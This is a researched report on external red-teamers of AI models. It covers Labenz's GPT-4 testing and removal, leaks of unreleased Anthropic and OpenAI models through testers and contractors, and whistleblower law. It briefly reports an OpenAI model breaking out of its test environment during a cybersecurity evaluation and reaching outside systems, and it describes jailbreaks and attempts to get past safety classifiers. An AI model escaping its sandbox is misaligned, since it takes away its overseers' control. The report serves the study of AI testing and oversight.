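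Labenz also asked what conditions the model had to meet before release, and how OpenAI would control more powerful models. Staff told him that this version wasn't final and that they had a plan, which they wouldn't describe. He supported releasing GPT-4 because he judged it too weak to cause a catastrophe, but he was worried about its successor. He told staff that he felt obliged to tell someone besides them, and remembers the reply as "You got to do what you got to do."

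He then described the model to a few friends in AI safety research, who had heard only rumours about it. They advised him to go to the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI, and his contacts put him in touch with a member. The member, whom Labenz hasn't named, had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but had never used it, and thanked him and promised to look into his concerns.

Meanwhile, another tester whom Labenz had consulted told OpenAI staff about their conversation. Labenz thinks this tester feared that spreading news of such a powerful model would speed up the race to build more. Staff called Labenz to a video meeting where, by his account, they said, "We've heard you're talking to people outside of OpenAI", and told him they were offboarding him. When the board member made enquiries, staff said Labenz was not to be trusted. The board member then wrote to Labenz that he was "guilty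 of indiscretions" and pursued the matter within the company.

### What others have confirmed

Murgia's article confirms that Labenz was on the red team, and other testers confirm the hourly rate he had heard about. Their findings also support his description of the early model. Lauren Kahn, a research fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, was surprised by the detail in the model's instructions for a cyberattack on military systems.

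The rest of the account (the fellow tester's report, the meeting with the board member and the reason for Labenz's removal) depends on Labenz's word. It is unclear whether OpenAI or the board member has responded publicly. Helen Toner, a board member at the time, later said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter (Fortune, 2024). This fits Labenz's picture of a poorly informed board, but it concerns a different product and doesn't confirm his conversation.

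Some of Labenz's account could be checked because the board member replied in writing. Labenz says he quotes the word "indiscretions" exactly. He is less sure of the conversation, and says his memory of it may have changed because he has recalled it so often.

Labenz at first told the story differently. *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*, an episode of his podcast The Cognitive Revolution, was recorded two weeks after the model's launch in March 2023. In it he criticised OpenAI's secrecy but said of his departure only that "Eventually the program wound down". In November he acknowledged leaving out how his involvement ended, and said that telling the story earlier would have seemed like an attack on OpenAI. He had also kept quiet about a criminal use of GPT-4 that OpenAI hadn't fully blocked, partly to avoid encouraging it and partly because he feared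 damaging his relationship with the company, which featured Waymark on its website. He spoke out when OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, for not being "consistently candid" with it. Labenz thought his experience might help explain that decision, though he doubted he had caused it.

### Breach or legitimate warning

Labenz doesn't say in his essay whether he had signed an NDA. He may not have, since he joined through a customer preview and a Slack invitation, but Waymark's contract with OpenAI could have included confidentiality terms. He and other testers discussed the model openly soon after its launch, so either any duty of confidentiality had ended by then or OpenAI chose not to enforce it. This is weak evidence of what he was free to say in October 2022, when the model was still secret.

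The main argument for removing him is that he described an unreleased model to friends whom OpenAI had not authorised to know about it. Doing so would almost certainly breach the terms OpenAI now sets for its biology bounties, or those Anthropic sets for its model safety bounty, however good his reasons. Staff who heard about the conversations secondhand also couldn't know how much he had revealed or whom he might tell next.

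Labenz had also stretched OpenAI's rule against testers running benchmarks, the standard sets of questions used to compare models. He avoided running them automatically but put individual benchmark questions to the model by hand, and the results helped him explain to his friends how good it was.

Going to the board is much easier to defend. The directors were responsible for overseeing OpenAI, so Labenz did not disclose the model to an outsider by telling one of them about it. He says he had also raised his concerns with staff first, and that they hadn't forbidden him to take them further. He considered contacting a newspaper or a member of Congress but decided against it.

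Labenz's conversations with friends are hard to separate from his approach to the board, because he needed an introduction. The programme gave him no way to reach anyone above the people who ran it. He could perhaps have asked to meet a director without describing the model, but he also wanted advice on whether his worries were reasonable. If he had promised confidentiality, he probably broke that promise by consulting his friends, and OpenAI had grounds to end his access. Staff cited his conversations with outsiders, and they may not have known about the board member until he mentioned it in the meeting, so it isn't clear that OpenAI removed him for going to the board.

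The treatment of his warning is harder to justify. The same staff whose work he had criticised told the board member that he couldn't be trusted. The board member assured him that they would keep trying to make sure OpenAI acted safely, but stopped discussing it with him. A breach of confidence is a reason to cut off someone's access to a model, but has little bearing on whether the faults he found are real.

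### What happened afterwards

Labenz soon became less worried. In November 2022 OpenAI launched ChatGPT with a weaker model and much better safeguards than he had seen in testing. He emailed the team to say he was pleased, and later warned that showing testers alarming behaviour without telling them anything about the plan could radicalise some of them. The team replied that they had learned from the first project and would do some things differently. By late 2023 he thought OpenAI's safety work was serious and that he had seen only a narrow part of it.

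His change of mind weakens his original criticism, since he had inferred from OpenAI's silence that it might be negligent. It also supports his complaint about secrecy, because OpenAI might have prevented the dispute by sharing a few facts about the release plan, without revealing anything about how it had trained the model.

OpenAI doesn't seem to have punished Labenz further. It kept Waymark on its website and later put him in touch with a grant recipient who could use his advice. In his essay, Labenz urged red-teaming organisations to write protections into their agreements, and governments to establish that developers can't cut off testers for reporting concerns. It is unclear whether OpenAI changed any of its rules because of the essay.

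### Other GPT-4 testers

Many of the testers Murgia interviewed thought OpenAI had assessed the model's safety rigorously. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University, who studies toxic language in AI models, said the company had "done a pretty darn good job at getting rid of overt toxicity". He had tried hard to make GPT-4 persuade him to undergo conversion therapy, including by claiming to be religious, but failed. Lauren Kahn and other security testers found that its answers became considerably safer during the project.

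Pakzad still found stereotypes about marginalised groups in later versions, and Gollo described biased answers about particular groups. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, wanted much more robust evaluations before AI models could act on the internet. Heather Frase of Georgetown University called for a public record of incidents and for testing to continue after release. Aviv Ovadya, then at Harvard, called for stronger testing in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), published two weeks after the launch.

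These accounts conflict with Labenz's less than they seem to. He left in about October 2022, before OpenAI had finished its work on the safeguards, while the others gave their accounts after the launch. Sap and Kahn were mostly judging the model's answers in their own fields, whereas Labenz was judging how OpenAI ran the project and whether it had a plan for the next model. Labenz also praised OpenAI's safety work in March 2023.

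Accounts differ more on whether OpenAI acted on testers' findings. Murgia reported that it used them to retrain GPT-4. Labenz had submitted a prompt, in the required format, that told the model to trick someone into revealing personal information and stated that this was a crime. He tried it again after each update and reported that it still worked. OpenAI thanked him each time, but the model didn't refuse the prompt until the version released in November 2023, and even that version complied with a subtler wording. OpenAI may have had more urgent faults to fix. Still, a tester who gets only thanks can't tell whether the company fixed a flaw, decided not to fix it or lost the report. Labenz could check because he had kept his prompts and the model was now public.

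### Later accounts and interview research

Later first-person accounts by freelance testers seem to be scarce. In January 2024 Evan Selinger, a philosopher, and Brenda Leong, a lawyer, wrote in the Boston Globe that red teaming "takes a deep emotional toll". *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) quotes them and cites their article as evidence that some testers must keep the flaws they find confidential. Testers can describe how the work feels without revealing a jailbreak, which may be why such accounts are easier to publish than accounts of a developer's conduct.

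Interviews can reach people who wouldn't speak under their own names. For *Organization Matters* (2025), Ren, Cheon and Li interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming in China, including in-house and outsourced testers, engineers and product managers. More than half had less than a year's experience. The researchers found that organisations marginalised vulnerable red-teamers, and that subtle risks to vulnerable users often went unnoticed until after release. They blame this partly on organisational resistance and inertia.

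The study covers few people in Labenz's position. Two participants worked for independent testing companies and two on government projects, as interns or outside experts. The researchers asked early participants to recommend others, so some probably knew each other and had similar experiences. But Labenz's account fits two patterns in earlier research that Ren and colleagues cite: outside experts supplied data but had little say in decisions, and staff who raised ethical concerns did so at personal risk.

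*Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) is based on 22 interviews of 40 to 60 minutes with AI practitioners, some of whom were students. The researchers relied on interviews because they could rarely watch the work. Companies often keep red teaming confidential, and university teams typically do the same until they publish. The questions were mainly about datasets, types of harm and ways of evaluating models, so the study is more useful for understanding methods than for understanding how developers treat testers.

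The main evidence on isolation comes from *AURA* (2024), a study by Zhang and colleagues of people who handle harmful content for AI companies. Pendse and colleagues compare its findings with research on content moderators, who get little recognition for their work. Some moderators began to wonder whether being able to do the job meant something was wrong with them, and Zhang and colleagues found similar experiences among red-teamers. But crowdworkers in an early Anthropic project felt positive about their tasks when the company measured their wellbeing.

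The evidence of distress is thinner than the number of papers suggests. Pendse and colleagues did no interviews of their own and rely heavily on *AURA* and the Boston Globe article. Gillespie and colleagues cite the same two sources, and the two papers share an author, Jina Suh. Gillespie and colleagues argue that dividing the work into separate, secretive parts can alienate the people who do it. This is plausible, and Labenz says he worked almost entirely alone, but nobody seems to have measured how common such alienation is among freelancers.

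### How NDAs and self-selection affect what the public hears

Testers can reliably describe their own treatment, such as what access they had and whether anyone answered their reports. They know much less about what the developer was doing elsewhere. For example, Labenz could reliably report that staff refused to describe their safety plan, but not whether the plan was good.

NDAs probably make public testimony too favourable. A developer is unlikely to object when a tester calls its testing rigorous, even if that technically reveals something confidential, but a tester who accuses it of ignoring a dangerous flaw usually can't give the supporting details.

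Testers may also stay silent for reasons unrelated to their contracts. Labenz kept quiet about the flaw OpenAI hadn't fixed, partly to protect his company's relationship with OpenAI. An academic may hope for early access to the next model, and a tester at a staffing firm may need another project. OpenAI had already removed Labenz when Murgia interviewed him in the spring of 2023, but her article lists him as a tester without quoting him or mentioning the removal. If he hadn't written his essay, he would seem to be part of a largely content group of testers.

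Even a fair sample could miss a few serious complaints. Suppose that 5 of the 50 GPT-4 testers had a serious complaint, and that a reporter interviewed 14 of the 50 at random. She would have an 18% chance of meeting none of the five. If each of the five had only a 50% chance of mentioning the complaint when interviewed, her chance of hearing none of the complaints would rise to 46%. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the lack of such complaints in Murgia's article is weak evidence that there were none.

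Self-selection can also make testers' experiences look worse than they were, because someone with a grievance is more likely to speak publicly than a tester who did 20 hours of work and was paid on time. Labenz was unusual in other ways too. He could afford to work unpaid for two months, knew people who could reach a director, and had a podcast where he could tell his story.

A fairer picture would require asking everyone in a cohort the same questions after the model's release, with the developer's written permission to answer. Anthropic did something similar on a small scale when it surveyed participants in its 2024 bounty about the hours they had worked. It could also have asked them whether anyone had responded to their concerns.

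## Incident reports: leaks traced to testers and contractors

Nathan Labenz told his own story, so the public knows whom he talked to and what OpenAI did about it. In other reported leaks, the source is usually anonymous and the developer says little, so it is often uncertain whether a tester was involved at all.

### Codenames and tester guidance at Anthropic

In May 2025, TestingCatalog, a website that reports on unreleased AI products, described red teaming of an Anthropic model codenamed Claude Neptune. It gave the end date as 18 May and said the testers were mainly trying to get past Anthropic's safety classifiers. It predicted a launch within weeks.

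TestingCatalog attributed the discovery to logs in Anthropic's Workbench, a web tool for trying out prompts. A tester may have passed these on, but an ordinary user inspecting the site could also have found the name. The end date and purpose of the testing make a tester the more likely source, since a tester would have known both. People were already discussing the codename on social media on 13 May, and Anthropic announced the bounty and its closing date the next day, so the leak revealed very little.

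Outsiders also seem to have misunderstood what Neptune was. The dates and the target match Anthropic's second bounty round, so Neptune was probably just the existing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with new safeguards. TestingCatalog was still right about the timing, because Anthropic launched Claude 4 on 22 May.

TestingCatalog's *Claude Neptune v3 shows major math gains in red team testing*, from mid-2025, is better evidence of a breach by a tester than the previous case. It quoted Anthropic's guidance to its red-teamers, which offered them a free alias "matching the configuration and classifiers currently used for Claude Opus 4". Testers also said that Neptune v3 could reliably solve mathematics problems that only a few models, such as OpenAI's o3, had solved before. The article's only example was a puzzle about how many eight-digit numbers one can make by rearranging 2, 0, 1, 9, 20 and 19.

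Someone in the programme almost certainly shared the guidance, unless an Anthropic employee did. Anthropic's current bounty terms would forbid both this and publishing a tester's impressions of the model. But the harm was slight. Anthropic now describes the alias in similar words on its programme page, and if the guidance was accurate, the testers may have been praising Opus 4, which was already on sale. TestingCatalog couldn't tell whether Neptune v3 was a new model.

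The evidence about Jupiter is weaker. TestingCatalog's *Anthropic tests Jupiter-v1-p ahead of its developer conference* (2026), published on 1 May, reported a new round of red teaming and suggested that Anthropic might announce a model at its conference on 6 May. TestingCatalog based that suggestion mostly on what had happened with Neptune a year earlier. It didn't explain how it had learned of the codename, and nobody has publicly identified a leaker.

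Anthropic doesn't seem to have responded publicly to any of these three leaks. A response would have confirmed the codenames, and the company had little to gain from pursuing someone over information that would soon be outdated.

### Claude Mythos Preview

The leak of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 was far more serious, because outsiders used a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release. *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities* (Nolan, 2026) reported on 26 March that an accidental data leak at Anthropic had already revealed the model's existence. The details had been stored in a publicly accessible database.

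Anthropic announced the preview on 7 April. It gave access to about 50 organisations, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorgan Chase, so they could find and fix flaws in their own software. In testing, the model had found thousands of previously unknown vulnerabilities and written working attacks for some of them.

Two weeks later, Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported that a few people in a private online forum had been using Mythos regularly since the day of the announcement. They belonged to a Discord channel that collects information about unreleased AI models, according to The Next Web's *Unauthorized users gained access to Anthropic’s restricted Mythos AI model*.

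The group reportedly combined two things:

- One member worked for an outside contractor that evaluates Anthropic's models, and had working credentials there.
- Hackers had earlier stolen data from the recruitment firm Mercor. The stolen data included details of Anthropic's past practices, which helped the group guess the web address where the new model would be.

SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) adds that the group avoided offensive cybersecurity tasks, reportedly so that Anthropic wouldn't notice. The members said they acted out of curiosity. Bloomberg's source also said the group could use other unreleased Anthropic models.

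Most of the story comes from one unnamed person, who feared reprisals. Several outlets covered it, but they largely repeated Bloomberg, so their agreement adds little evidence. Bloomberg did see screenshots and a live demonstration, which would be hard to fake. The claim about other unreleased models has no similar support.

Anthropic said it was investigating a report of unauthorised access "through one of our third-party vendor environments", meaning systems that an outside supplier uses to work with its models. It had found no sign that the activity went beyond that supplier or affected Anthropic's own systems. It is unclear when the group lost access, but it reportedly still had it on 23 April, when Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) covered the story in *A group of users leaked Anthropic’s AI model Mythos*. VPNCentral's *Unauthorized users reportedly accessed Anthropic’s restricted Mythos cyber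 model through vendor environment* noted that Anthropic hadn't said whether it or the supplier had cut the group off.

#### How this differs from a leak by a red-teamer

An approved red-teamer who leaks a jailbreak gives away something the developer deliberately let her have. The Discord group, by contrast, had no permission to use Mythos, and it isn't clear that the contractor did either. The contractor's credentials were for evaluating Anthropic's models, but the group still had to guess where Mythos was. If Anthropic and the supplier had limited each person's login to the models they were working on, even a correct guess might not have given the group access.

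The contracts also differ. Testers in Anthropic's bounty sign an NDA with Anthropic, which can remove them from the programme directly. The contractor presumably answered to the supplier, and the other members of the group may have had no contract with either company. An NDA can discourage signatories from sharing credentials, but it doesn't deter people who never signed it.

However, the news accounts don't explain what kind of evaluation the contractor did, and it may have included red teaming. Many freelancers also work through suppliers, so they could face tighter controls because of this case. Nothing suggests that any of Mercor's freelancers leaked anything. Hackers stole the company's data, and its testers could not have prevented that by being more discreet.

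David Lindner, chief information security officer at the software company Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the leak "was bound to happen" because thousands of people probably had access through the partner companies. That is a reasonable point about large groups, but it doesn't explain this case well, since the reported route ran through a contractor rather than a partner company. Lindner also concluded that China must already have the model, but his only evidence was that a Discord group had gained access to it.

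### The alleged resale of Oceanus

The most important case for freelance red-teamers, if true, is also one of the least certain. On 3 June 2026 people noticed a model called claude-oceanus-v1-p in Anthropic's developer console, and red-teamers reportedly received access the same day. Within hours, someone had allegedly resold access through a China-based proxy service for $16 per million input tokens, according to Cyber Security News. Anthropic then reportedly paused access for the wider cohort while it investigated.

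A proxy service passes its customers' queries to a model through accounts it controls, and returns the answers. Proxies are popular in China because Anthropic doesn't sell access there. In *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), Anthropic describes how the operators open thousands of accounts with false identities, stolen payment cards and stolen API keys, the codes that let software use a customer's account. Some also record their customers' conversations and sell them to companies that train rival models. If someone did sell Oceanus this way, the proxy could have recorded everything the model produced.

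Input tokens are the tokens a user sends to the model, and a million of them is roughly 750,000 English words. Proxies have resold ordinary Claude access for as little as 10% of the official price, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off*. But the Oceanus price was well above Anthropic's standard rates, which makes sense for a model that buyers couldn't get anywhere else.

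A high price doesn't prove that the seller had the model. Some proxies serve a different model from the one they advertise, and buyers who had never used Oceanus would have struggled to notice. The seller could have been a tester, someone who had stolen a tester's login, or a fraud with no access to Oceanus.

Resale also looks like a poor way for a tester to make money. At $16 per million tokens, a seller would have to pass on about 2.2 billion input tokens, or more than a million prompts of 2,000 tokens each, to earn $35,000, the top prize in Anthropic's current bounty. This leaves out any charge for the model's answers, which could raise the income considerably, and the proxy's share, which would lower it. Even so, that much traffic would be conspicuous on a single tester's account. Someone might still prefer a small, certain income to the chance of a prize, particularly with stolen access.

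#### What later sources confirm

Early coverage varied in caution. Cyber Security News stated the compromised distribution as fact in its headline, although it called the resale alleged and the pause reported. VPNCentral's *Rumored Claude Oceanus Model Sparks Red-Team Leak Questions* found no statement from Anthropic confirming the model, the resale or the pause, and advised readers to treat the claims as allegations.

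There is slightly more evidence that the model existed. TestingCatalog relayed posts from 5 June showing what users said were its outputs, including elaborate 3D graphics. These could have come from a tester, a buyer or someone passing off another model's work, and TestingCatalog acknowledged that nobody had independently confirmed the model's abilities. If the cohort lost access within hours of 3 June, the users must have made any genuine outputs before the pause or reached the model some other way.

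Nothing published since then seems to settle the matter. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), dated 12 June, describes thousands of hours of red teaming before the launch of Claude Fable 5 but doesn't mention Oceanus or a leak by a tester. The omission means little, because the statement was about a dispute with the government over a jailbreak. Oceanus may have been an early version of Fable 5 or of the more restricted Mythos 5, both of which Anthropic had released by that date, but the company doesn't appear to have said so.

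Anthropic's September misuse report covers the period when the resale supposedly happened. Its section on copying by rival companies discusses proxies at length but doesn't mention Oceanus. The report also reports no attempts to copy Mythos 5 or Mythos Preview. This doesn't rule out the resale, since someone who buys access to an unreleased model may just want to try it rather than copy it.

Nobody has publicly identified a culprit, and there is no sign that Anthropic changed its terms for testers because of the incident. If the pause happened, honest bounty participants lost their chance to earn because of one person's actions, and Anthropic lost testing time shortly before a major launch.

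### Comparable cases at other developers

OpenAI had a much better documented leak in November 2024, when a group of artists published a way to use Sora, its unreleased video generator. *OpenAI’s Sora video tool was leaked by a group of artists* (Goldman, 2024) describes how they put it on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models and demonstrations. Anyone could then generate ten-second videos. OpenAI blocked access after about three hours, according to SiliconANGLE's *Artists briefly leak access to OpenAI’s Sora video generator* (2024).

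The artists explained the leak in an open letter. They said OpenAI had promised to make them "early testers, red teamers, and creative partners", as quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI’s Sora video generator (briefly) leaked in protest by early users*. But they felt the company was using them as unpaid publicity, and complained that everything they made with Sora needed its approval. OpenAI replied that taking part was voluntary and that it would keep supporting artists through grants and other programmes. It required them only to use Sora responsibly and keep confidential details private, according to The Decoder's *Artists leak OpenAI's Sora video model to protest unpaid work* (2024).

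It is doubtful whether the artists were red-teamers in the usual sense. OpenAI also had a formal external red team for Sora, with members in nine countries. The *Sora System Card* says this team tested more than 15,000 generations between September and December 2024. It is unclear whether any of the artists belonged to it, or whether its members also lost access when OpenAI suspended the early users.

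The case is still useful because the artists acted on a grievance about how they were treated. Screening for criminal records or conflicts of interest would probably not have flagged them, but paying them or letting them publish freely might have prevented the leak. The case also shows the advantage of keeping a model on the developer's own servers. The artists had shared only a means of access, so OpenAI could end the leak by switching that access off. Meta couldn't do this in March 2023, when someone posted its LLaMA model on the forum 4chan about a week after the company began giving copies to approved researchers. Those researchers weren't red-teamers, and nobody has publicly established who posted the model.

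Codenames of OpenAI models get out too. In June 2026 TestingCatalog relayed a post naming two versions of GPT-5.6 that OpenAI was supposedly testing, kindle-alpha and kepler-alpha. The post gave no source for the names. No comparable case of a tester leaking from Google or xAI seems to be public, though it is unclear how many individual testers they use.

### Known action against testers

No AI developer appears to have publicly sued an individual red-teamer for breaking confidentiality. In known cases, developers have mostly responded by cutting off access. OpenAI removed Labenz from the GPT-4 project and suspended Sora's early users, and Anthropic reportedly paused the Oceanus cohort. Coverage of the Sora leak mentions no legal action or permanent ban against any particular artist.

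Developers have good reasons not to sue over leaks. A lawsuit would draw attention to the leaked information, might expose the terms of the NDA, and would require proof of who was responsible. Suing an unpaid artist would also look terrible. Removing a tester is quicker and cheaper.

Developers probably punish testers privately more often than the public record shows. A developer could expel a tester, withhold a reward or not invite them back, and the tester might not want to publicize it. Anthropic's bounty terms would also make it risky for an expelled tester to describe what happened.

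Anthropic says that when it detects signs of unauthorised resale, it can require users to verify their identity, and that it bans accounts that fail. This policy applies to its services generally, and there is no public sign that Anthropic has used it against an invited tester. Bans are a weak remedy against large proxy operations. When Anthropic banned a pool of nearly 5,000 fraudulent accounts that it linked to the Chinese company Alibaba, the traffic quickly moved to a second pool. A ban should work better against a red-teamer, who needs an invitation and may have had to show a passport.

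### What harm the leaks caused

Leaks can reveal a planned launch, expose a model's safeguards, or let unauthorised people use a capable model. These harms call for different precautions, and some are more common than others among the known cases.

| Case | Launch secrecy | Safeguards | Unauthorised use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neptune | Codename and approximate timing | Only the target of the testing, which Anthropic soon announced | None reported |
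| Neptune v3 | Codename and testers' impressions | Which classifiers the alias used | None reported |
| Jupiter | Codename and possible timing | None reported | None reported |
| Mythos Preview | Little left to spoil | None reported | Regular use for at least two weeks |
| Oceanus | Codename and possible outputs | None reported | Alleged resale |
| Sora | Little, since OpenAI had already shown the model | None reported | Public use for about three hours |

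The most common harm from leaks is early disclosure of a launch, which is usually also the least serious. Competitors may adjust their plans when they learn that a launch is close, and customers may put off buying. TestingCatalog observed that red-teamers have typically received access a week or two before a wider release, so a codename alone can help outsiders estimate the release date. Most of this information loses its value on launch day, but codenames might do more lasting damage by revealing how a developer names its models. "Jupiter-v1-p" and "claude-oceanus-v1-p" both end in "-v1-p", and the Discord group reportedly found Mythos by guessing from Anthropic's habits.

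Unauthorised use can be much worse, depending on the model and who gets hold of it. The Mythos group reportedly did no harm, but an attacker with the same access could have used the model to find flaws in other people's software. A similar leak from Anthropic's bounties would do less damage, because participants normally test a model with its safeguards in place.

None of the six cases publicly exposed a working jailbreak, a set of test questions or a weakness in a classifier, even though the bounty NDAs are largely meant to protect such things. Testers may be careful with the most dangerous material, or they may rarely have any. Anthropic's 2024 round, for instance, produced no universal jailbreak to leak. Such leaks may also be harder to detect, because someone selling a jailbreak wants to hide it from the developer, whereas people usually post codenames to get attention.

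A reported jailbreak contributed to a dispute between Anthropic and the US government in June 2026. Anthropic understood that someone had shared a possible jailbreak of Fable 5 with the government, which ordered the company to suspend foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. In response, Anthropic disabled both models for every customer. It considered the technique narrow and said other public models could find the same minor flaws without a jailbreak. Anthropic didn't say who had shared the technique, and there is no evidence that one of its testers did.

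### Why these cases give no leak rate

The counts of known leaks and of testers are too unreliable to produce a meaningful leak rate. OpenAI hasn't published the size of its network or how many people have joined its biology bounties, and Anthropic doesn't say how many take part in its current programme. Some people also test several models, so a rate per person would differ from a rate per campaign.

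The number of leaks is even less certain. Of the people behind the cases above, only the Sora artists openly took responsibility. The Neptune v3 case probably involved an admitted tester, the Mythos case involved a contractor, and the rest may have had nothing to do with testers. One person could also have been behind several of the Anthropic codename leaks, while a single story about a model could have several sources.

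Nobody knows what share of leaks becomes public, so news reports alone can't establish how often testers leak. Suppose developers have admitted 1,000 testers and the news has exposed three of them as leakers. If half of all leakers are exposed this way, about six testers leaked, or 0.6%, but if only one in 50 is, about 150 did, or 15%.

The leaks that become public are also unlikely to be typical. A tester who tells a friend about a model over dinner leaves no trace, and a criminal can pass for an ordinary bounty participant. In its September report, Anthropic describes an attacker who claimed to have collected HackerOne rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 from two companies that the attacker had broken into and extorted. These were apparently ordinary security bounties, not red-teaming programmes, but a developer could have a similar participant in its red-teaming programme without knowing it.

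For the same reasons, the concentration of cases at Anthropic doesn't show that its testers are less discreet than others. Websites and Discord groups watch the company closely, it runs an ongoing programme with many outside participants, and its models' names have appeared in tools that customers can inspect. A developer with fewer reported leaks might have more careful testers, fewer testers, or less attention from people who publish leaks.

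Developers could improve on this by publishing how many testers they admitted each year, how many breaches they confirmed and how many people they expelled, without naming anyone. Those totals would give a minimum rate, because they would omit breaches the developers never noticed.

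## Legal texts and policy arguments: when a tester may speak out

An NDA is a contract, and a statute can override it. A tester with a serious warning may need both immunity, which stops the developer from suing her over what she disclosed, and protection against retaliation, which stops it from punishing her in other ways, such as ending her access or refusing to hire her again. In the United States, independent contractors often have some immunity but little protection against retaliation, because most whistleblower laws for private companies are part of employment law.

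Five texts could apply to a red-teamer. The table gives their status in early December 2026.

| Text | Includes independent contractors? | What a person may report | To whom | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | Yes | A suspected violation of law | Government officials or a lawyer, in confidence | In force since 2016 |
| Rule 21F-17 (US) | Yes | A possible violation of securities law | Staff of the securities regulator | In force |
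| SB 53 (California) | No | A breach of the act or, for some employees, a catastrophic risk | The state attorney general, federal authorities and certain people in the company | In force since January 2026 |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | Yes, though perhaps not all testers | A violation of federal law or a neglected danger | Regulators, law enforcement, Congress and managers | Proposed |
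| EU whistleblower directive | Yes | A breach of the EU's AI Act | The company, the authorities and sometimes the public | Applies to the AI Act since August 2026 |

### Trade-secret immunity

An unreleased model and the details of its safeguards may be trade secrets. Under the U.S. Code's *Economic espionage* chapter, a person who steals a trade secret can go to prison for up to 10 years. To commit this offence, the person must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and must intend or know that the theft will injure the owner. The offence therefore fits a tester who resells access to a model much better than one who warns about it.

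The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 protects any individual from liability under federal and state trade-secret law for disclosing a secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, if the sole purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. Employers must mention this immunity in their confidentiality agreements, and the statute counts contractors and consultants as employees for this purpose. If a company leaves out the notice, the NDA remains valid, but the company can't recover exemplary damages or legal fees in a trade-secret case against the person who signed it.

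The immunity has two large gaps for red-teamers. First, a model can be dangerous without anyone having broken the law, and a tester who reports only the danger may not qualify. Second, the immunity covers only claims under trade-secret law, so a developer might still sue for breach of the NDA. American courts often refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported a crime to the authorities, but it is harder to predict how they would treat a report of a reckless launch that broke no law.

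### Reports to the securities regulator

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates American financial markets. Its rule *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*, published in the eCFR, prohibits anyone from impeding an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation, including by threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement. The individual doesn't have to be an employee.

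A tester could use it if, for example, a developer told investors that its model had passed a safety test she knew it had failed. It wouldn't help her report a dangerous model if the developer had told investors the truth about it.

The SEC still enforces the rule. PLI's *A Continuing Enforcement Priority* reports that Foot Locker, a shoe retailer, paid a $148,000 penalty in May 2026 for using separation agreements whose wording violated the rule. An NDA that actually forbade a tester to disclose anything about a programme to anyone would carry the same risk, so developers have a good reason to put an exception in the full contract even though their public summaries have none.

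### California's SB 53

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. They must not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks.

All employees may report breaches of the act to the authorities. Only those responsible for dealing with the risk of critical safety incidents may also report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law. The danger must stem from the risk of a single incident killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage, and the harm must arise in one of the ways the act lists, such as expert-level help with a biological weapon. OnLabor's *The Fight to Protect AI Whistleblowers* points out that the act also applies to contracts, so a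 company can't use a broad NDA to remove these employees' protection.

SB 53's whistleblower protections don't cover contractors. LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* calls this omission particularly significant because AI companies often use contractors for red teaming and safety evaluations. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* also criticizes the law for leaving out consultants and external auditors. New York's general whistleblower law is broader, since it protects contractors and covers reports of public health dangers that don't involve a violation.

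A contractor could argue in court that she is really an employee. LawAI thinks this argument might succeed for people who work full time for one company on long contracts. California also presumes that paid workers are employees unless the company proves otherwise, though it exempts many professional services. A professor who tests one model for 20 hours would probably have a weak case.

SB 53 may still help contractors indirectly. The trade-secret immunity applies only to reports of legal violations, and SB 53 makes some reckless or deceptive conduct by large developers illegal. A freelancer who believes that a developer is breaking its own safety framework can therefore tell the California attorney general in confidence without facing a trade-secret claim. The developer could still end her contract for doing so.

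### The proposed federal act

U.S. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* in May 2025. It would protect people who report a developer's failure to respond appropriately to "a substantial and specific danger" to public safety, public health or national security, even if the developer had broken no law. It would also protect reports of security lapses that could let someone steal advanced AI. The bill expressly includes current and former independent contractors, and no contract could waive its protections. It covers reports to officials, Congress and people in the company, but not to the press.

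In *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026) argue that the broader definition of danger is essential. They cite an OpenAI model that broke out of its test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and reached the systems of Hugging Face, the model-sharing site. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had foreseen this and warned the government.

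The bill also might not protect every red-teamer. It defines an employer as someone who pays a covered individual for work, so a bounty participant who wins nothing, or a volunteer like Labenz, might have no "employer" to hold responsible. Testers at a staffing firm are paid by the firm, not the developer, so the bill might not stop the developer from excluding them. AIWI, which has proposed amendments, warns that the bill could leave evaluators contracted to test frontier models unprotected.

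The remedies would suit employees better than freelancers. A successful complainant would get her position back, twice her lost pay, and compensation that includes legal costs. If a developer removed a tester with 20 hours of work left at $100 an hour, her doubled pay would be $4,000. She could lose much more from damage to her reputation, but she would have to prove that damage.

The bill has gained support but has not become law. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* reports that twenty-two groups endorsed it in a letter to the chairman of the Senate committee responsible for it. In June 2026, Grassley and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections, also covering contractors, as an amendment to the annual defence bill. Congress was still working on that bill in early December, and it is unclear whether the final version will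 include the amendment.

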